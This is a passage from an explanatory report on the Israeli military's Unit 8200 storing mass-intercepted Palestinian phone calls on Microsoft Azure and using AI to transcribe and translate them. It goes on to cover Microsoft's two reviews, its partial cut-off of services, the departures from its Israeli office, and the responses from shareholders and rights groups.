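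Several sources defended the system, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said it was reassuring to know that the system would pick up a caller who said he wanted to become a martyr. The sources did not say how many attacks had been prevented or give an example that outsiders could check. Unit 8200 also failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, over which Sariel resigned in September 2024, according to Berger. The sources' claim could still be true, because a system can miss a planned invasion and still catch lone attackers, which was the problem Sariel had set out to solve.

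### Where AI comes in

Storing phone calls doesn't require AI, but an archive of this size is of limited use without software to transcribe, translate and search it, because no staff could listen to millions of calls a day.

An intelligence officer described to the Associated Press transcribing and translating intercepted calls on Azure, which is the closest link between Microsoft's AI and recordings like those in the archive. Mednick and colleagues also report that intercepted calls are attached to a person's profile, with the time of the call and the participants' names and numbers. Officers have to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see a translated transcript. That extra step matters because transcription software can make serious errors. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper model sometimes produces text that nobody said. The military says that someone who knows Arabic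 is supposed to check translations.

Unit 8200 also had its own language models. +972 Magazine's March 2025 article *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* describes small models that transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and sort the results. Two sources said the army used them to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders who didn't know Arabic could read the translations themselves and choose people to arrest. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month in his area".

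The unit was also training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations, because existing models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. One source put the training material at 100 billion words. Even a call telling someone to come outside was valuable for training. The training set and the archive on Azure probably overlap, since both consist of Palestinians' conversations that Unit 8200 intercepted, but no source says that the unit used Azure to train the model or trained it on recordings stored there.

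It is therefore uncertain how much of the analysis of the calls ran on Microsoft's AI and how much on the unit's own. The evidence linking the calls to automated targeting is weaker still. The testimony about airstrikes, and the same officer's account of checking Azure material against the army's targeting systems, make it likely that some of the calls informed the choice of targets. But no source describes the archive automatically feeding calls into a program that selects targets, so that link is an inference.

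The joint investigation gives much stronger evidence that cloud storage was central to the harm than that AI was. Some summaries overlook this difference. For example, OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's public monitor of harm involving AI, treats Azure itself as an AI system and calls AI "central to the harm caused".

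### What Microsoft knew

According to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership with Unit 8200 "critical" for Microsoft at the 2021 meeting and promised resources for it. The unit told Microsoft that it planned to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. Microsoft's leaders saw a business opportunity, and one document calls the relationship "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure. In 2023 the company estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and noted that the unit's leaders hoped to store ten times as much data within a few years.

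A Microsoft spokesperson described the work differently, saying that apart from the standard commercial relationship, it was about cybersecurity and protecting Israel from attacks by states and terrorists. The spokesperson said Unit 8200 had wanted to assess the security of data on Azure and had tested protections that Microsoft also offers to banks and retailers. The company said it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their phone calls through its services, and denied that its leadership had been involved in the project.

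Microsoft said that Nadella attended the meeting "for 10 minutes at the end" and that "no discussion took place" of the data the unit planned to move, according to Ynetnews' *IDF uses Microsoft cloud to monitor Palestinians, report says*. Microsoft also said that Nadella's only later contact with Sariel was a condolence card Sariel sent after Nadella's son died, but a senior source in the unit recalled that Sariel "bragged a lot" about his connection with Nadella. The two accounts of the meeting could both be true, since ten minutes is long enough to call a partnership critical and the unit could have given the 70% figure to other executives. Sariel also had a reason to exaggerate the connection, because he was selling an expensive project to doubtful colleagues.

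Microsoft's description of the work as cybersecurity is harder to accept, because Unit 8200 planned to move most of its data to Microsoft and then increase the amount tenfold. The documents are good evidence that Microsoft knew it would hold a great deal of secret intelligence.

The documents do not show that Microsoft's leaders knew the intelligence would consist of civilians' phone calls. They do not appear to state any purpose for the project beyond deepening the partnership, and the summaries of the 2021 meeting never mention Palestinians. +972 Magazine takes this as a sign of how little the company cared about Palestinians' privacy, but it is equally consistent with Microsoft's claim that nobody told its leaders what the data would be.

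Staff in Israel probably knew more. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but had heard that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. In the January 2025 investigation, an officer who had developed a surveillance system with Azure staff before the war told +972 Magazine that the staff had come to an army base to discuss running the system on Microsoft's cloud because it used so much data. Both sources are anonymous and could be the same person, but it would be odd if engineers who worked with the unit every day had no idea what they were helping to store.

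### The Israeli military's two answers

Before publication, the military's spokesperson said that its work with civilian companies was based on "regulated and legally supervised agreements" and that it acted under international law to counter terrorism. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the archive's existence. Sariel declined to comment and referred the reporters to the spokesperson.

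After publication, the military sent a second statement, which thanked Microsoft for supporting its cybersecurity and said that the company "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because Microsoft (2025) had confirmed in May that the defence ministry was an Azure customer, and Azure exists to store and process data. The military may have meant something narrower, for example that it handled the data itself and Microsoft only rented out the servers. But that would also conflict with the leaked documents, in which Microsoft's engineers and the unit design the system together. In September, Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the storage in the Netherlands.

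## What did Microsoft cut off, and what did its inquiries establish?

Between May 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft made four public statements on how the Israeli military used its technology. In the first, it reported finding nothing wrong. Four months later, it cut off part of its service to the military, but it has published very little of what it learned in between.

### From "no evidence" to "elements"

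In its statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft responded to the press investigations of that winter. It said that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure, Microsoft's AI or its other software to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israel Ministry of Defense (IMOD) had broken the terms of service. Microsoft also disclosed that in the weeks after 7 October 2023 it had given the Israeli government emergency help beyond its ordinary contracts, to rescue hostages. It said it had approved some requests and refused others.

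Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry runs on other companies' clouds, so this finding did not cover those uses.

On 15 August, nine days after the joint investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine what the company called "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft said that storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance would break its standard terms, and it promised to publish the factual findings.

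Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the interim result in an email to employees on 25 September. Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and Smith named two: the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. He did not name Unit 8200, describe the stored data or say outright that anyone had broken the terms. But the Guardian's sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials the week before that the unit had violated the terms by storing the surveillance data on Azure, according to the Irish Examiner's reprint of the newspaper's report, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

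Covington then finished its work, and in June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that the factual findings "remain the same". It adds no new facts about the data and neither repeats nor withdraws the May 2025 finding of no evidence of harm.

The two reviews probably had access to much the same records. Unit 8200 had been using the Dutch storage for about three years, so this use should also have been visible in Microsoft's accounts in May 2025. By August the investigators knew what to look for, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access itself.

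Microsoft confirmed that the ministry had used storage and AI services in ways that fitted The Guardian's reporting, and then acted as if the rest were probably true. Some later accounts credit it with a fuller admission. A 2026 shareholder proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice centre, says that Microsoft "confirmed claims by The Guardian".

### What stopped and what continued

Azure customers buy services through subscriptions, accounts that group services for billing and access. A large customer may have hundreds. Microsoft disabled "specified IMOD subscriptions and their services", including particular cloud storage and AI services. It has not published a list of the disabled subscriptions or said how many there were.

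*Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement to Microsoft shareholders from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, reports that the Israeli military has at least 635 active subscriptions, though the count may predate the cut-off. When the Associated Press asked Microsoft how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of its subscriptions, the company would not answer, according to the AP report in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

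In June 2026 Microsoft said it still provided the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, and still helped protect Israel's networks against outside attack. Smith had said in August 2025 that cybersecurity made up the "vast majority" of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military.

The AI services that continue include translation, which officers had used on intercepted calls. Units other than the one Microsoft cut off can apparently still buy it, subject to the terms of service.

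### The data had already left

The archive had probably been gone for over a month when Microsoft acted. Sources familiar with the transfer told the Guardian that Unit 8200 moved it out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the joint investigation. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the Guardian, or to CBS News when it asked about the plan for *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the data arrived there. Microsoft's 2026 summary mentions the plan but cites only "public reporting".

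If the sources are right about the dates, the files may have left the Netherlands before Microsoft hired Covington, and even reviewers willing to open them might have found little there.

Israeli officials played down the effect. An unnamed security official told the Associated Press that the decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials quoted in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing.

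Israeli journalists were more concerned than the officials. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that losing the ability to store the calls could harm national security, because the military listens to them for signs of planned attacks. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, adapting to a new supplier and retraining staff could take months. The officials and the journalists can both be right, since an archive can survive intact while the tools for searching it have to be rebuilt elsewhere. The officials also had an obvious reason to say that the sanction had done no harm.

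### Can a supplier ban surveillance without reading the data?

Microsoft, Covington and the technical consultants worked from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the ministry had stored.

Billing and usage records can show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services it uses, but not whether the storage holds phone calls or drone footage, whose voices are on a recording, or whether an officer used the recording to choose a target. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) notes that the inquiry therefore did not establish what the military had stored on Azure or how it used that material.

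Emails and internal documents could have shown what Microsoft's own staff knew. The joint investigation drew on leaked files of this kind. Covington could have looked into what staff knew without opening any of the ministry's data. If it did, Microsoft has not published the findings. According to JURIST's *Human rights groups tell Microsoft to suspend business with Israel government*, the company was still on record in October 2025 as having "no information" about the kind of data Unit 8200 stored.

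Microsoft defends the rule as a protection of privacy. Smith wrote that customers must be able to rely on its services with "rock solid trust". Hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential files on Azure, and few would do so if Microsoft would open them because of an accusation in a newspaper. Governments would also demand the same access to the files of people they dislike. Inspecting the files in this case would also have meant more strangers listening to Palestinians' private calls.

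The people on the recordings were not Microsoft's customers and had not agreed to anything. The rule against looking at customers' data protected the confidentiality of the agency that had recorded them. Smith based both that rule and the ban on mass surveillance on a right to privacy, but here the two conflicted.

A supplier can still enforce the ban to some extent. In September 2025 Microsoft compared outside reporting with its own usage figures and disabled the subscriptions. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used those services within the terms. Asking the customer to explain its use is a sensible way to enforce a rule without reading the customer's files. But it works only if someone reports a suspected violation, which in this case took about three years and a leak to journalists.

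Microsoft could have asked sooner what the data was, and it had good reason to, because a signals intelligence agency was planning to move most of its data to the cloud. Its hostage assistance in 2023 shows that it could judge Israeli requests one at a time when it chose to. Even when a supplier asks, though, a customer can lie, switch to another subscription or change supplier.

Berger asks where such a ban should end. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, then the army's use of Word, Excel and Windows might be a problem too. A reasonable test is how much the surveillance depends on the product, and Azure made the call archive possible in a way that Excel did not.

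Berger also argues that courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, leaving cloud companies among the few outside checks on them. But he warns that agencies may avoid private suppliers altogether if those suppliers can cut them off at will, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions.

### The shake-up at Microsoft Israel

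In early May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales subsidiary, was leaving after four years, but gave no reason. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from headquarters had come to Israel several weeks earlier to examine sales to the defence ministry, and had summoned Haimovich. They were looking into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to Globes, the inquiry covered units besides Unit 8200 and found patterns of use that Microsoft considered violations.

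Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* calls it the government division, which seems more likely given what the team was examining. Microsoft France then ran the Israeli office until August, when Microsoft named Nati Amsterdam, a former head of Nvidia's Israeli business, general manager.

Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes report, which relies on unnamed sources. The report's figure of about 15,000 current and former employees protesting around the 2025 Build conference is almost certainly wrong, since it is far above any number the campaign has claimed. The departures and the temporary French management are better established than the account of what the investigators found. According to The Decoder, The Guardian separately reported that the inquiry had examined whether Israeli employees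 felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. Microsoft's June 2026 summary mentions neither the loyalty question nor the departures.

The summary does announce five changes:

1. Microsoft will strengthen its review of national security contracts before it signs them.
2. It will re-examine how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
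3. It will periodically review its rules on acceptable use and national security work as projects and political conditions change.
4. It will give employees more guidance on those rules and on when to raise a question with their superiors.
5. It has opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about how Microsoft develops or supplies its technology, anonymously if they wish.

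The change on clearances addresses a real weakness, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be legally barred from telling headquarters. Stronger checks before signing also make sense, because that is when Microsoft has the most power to demand answers. However, none of the five commitments gives Microsoft a right to audit a high-risk customer, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that they are general and have no deadlines. Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2025) had already described the reporting channel to shareholders the previous November.

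The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026. Globes reported in May that both sides wanted to continue on a smaller scale. It estimated that defence computing units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, which would leave Microsoft supplying mainly simple applications such as desktop software. If the reported Nimbus limits on refusing service apply to the work that moved, Microsoft's decision may have pushed the military towards suppliers with less freedom to cut off service.

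### Why Microsoft acted

The joint investigation is the most likely cause of the cut-off. Microsoft began its second review nine days after publication, limited it to the Guardian's allegations and then thanked the newspaper for information that had "helped inform" the review.

In Democracy Now!'s *After Protests, Microsoft Cuts Off Israel's Access to Cloud Services* (2025), Hossam Nasr called both reviews a direct result of the campaign's organising and noted that Microsoft had published the first one days before Build. The August dates fit this explanation less well, because Microsoft announced the Covington review several days before the encampment and the sit-in. Nasr says the company was trying to head off protests it expected. This is possible, and Smith's email, which acknowledged that many employees cared about the issue, shows that staff opinion mattered to the company. But Nasr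 is wrong to claim that the protests were the only cause, because the review depended on facts that journalists had uncovered.

On 1 July 2025, before the August reporting, about 60 shareholders asked Microsoft to report on how well it prevented customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *59 Microsoft shareholders publish powerful exempt solicitation* puts their combined holding at more than $80 million. That was only about 0.002% of a company worth over $3 trillion, so the shareholders had little financial power over Microsoft, though they could embarrass it.

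The proposal did much better when it came to a vote on 5 December 2025, winning 26.34%, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, supported the proposal, while its competitor Glass Lewis opposed it. Microsoft's board recommended voting against it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, did the same, calling the proposal politically motivated and linking it to the movement to boycott Israel.

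This vote came too late to explain the September decision, but it may have influenced the reforms. Microsoft told shareholders about its new reporting channel a month before the meeting. The proposal is on the agenda again for 8 December 2026, this time filed by investors who hold more than $300 million in shares.

Legal risk in Europe is the hardest motive to assess, because Microsoft has never given it as a reason and the evidence is circumstantial. Globes reported that Microsoft feared the ministry's use of its systems had exposed the company to legal and regulatory trouble in Europe, and the only storage Smith mentioned in September was in the Netherlands.

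The Rights Forum, a Dutch advocacy group, and the campaign organisation Ekō filed the Dutch privacy complaint on 7 December 2026. The complaint relies on records from a Microsoft whistleblower and concerns Al-Munasseq, an app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel or get medical care. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch servers, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*.

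The app requires permit holders to prove that they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with their location switched on. The complaint also describes capabilities that could allow round-the-clock tracking, but the groups present this as a risk and do not claim to have proof that it has happened. They argue that European data protection law requires special care with biometric data. According to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), Microsoft replied that it would answer any questions from regulators and that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor what customers run on its cloud.

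### Reactions and legal warnings

Human rights organisations welcomed the cut-off but asked Microsoft to go further. The next day, 26 September, Amnesty International (2025) called on the company to investigate all its contracts and sales of surveillance and AI technology to Israel. The same day, Human Rights Watch and five other groups urged Microsoft in a private letter to re-examine every contract with the Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. They published the letter on 10 October. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes the September decision as "an important first step".

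The campaign called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but only a partial one. Nasr said Microsoft had withdrawn a small part of its services from one unit, which was probably not the deadliest of its military customers. He said the campaign would continue until Microsoft met all its demands.

In Israel, Ynetnews described the cutoff as a precedent that other technology companies might follow. It also reported resentment, because veterans of Unit 8200 had founded several of the start-ups on which Microsoft built its security business. It predicted that some Israeli customers would leave Microsoft, but said the company might quietly restore the services.

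In December 2025 a coalition of lawyers' groups went further than the human rights organisations, telling Microsoft in a formal notice that there was a "reasonable and credible basis" to conclude that its Israeli contracts contributed to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Many of the same groups sent a second warning on 7 December 2026, the evening before the annual meeting. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) names the Abolitionist Law Center and the European Legal Support Center among the senders. The groups want Microsoft to publish its full factual findings on Unit 8200, commission an independent investigation of all its Israeli government contracts, and end any service that may contribute to violations of international law.

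The letters contain allegations by advocates, and Israel denies committing genocide. The letters could still matter in a later lawsuit, because a detailed written warning makes it harder for a company to argue that it did not know.
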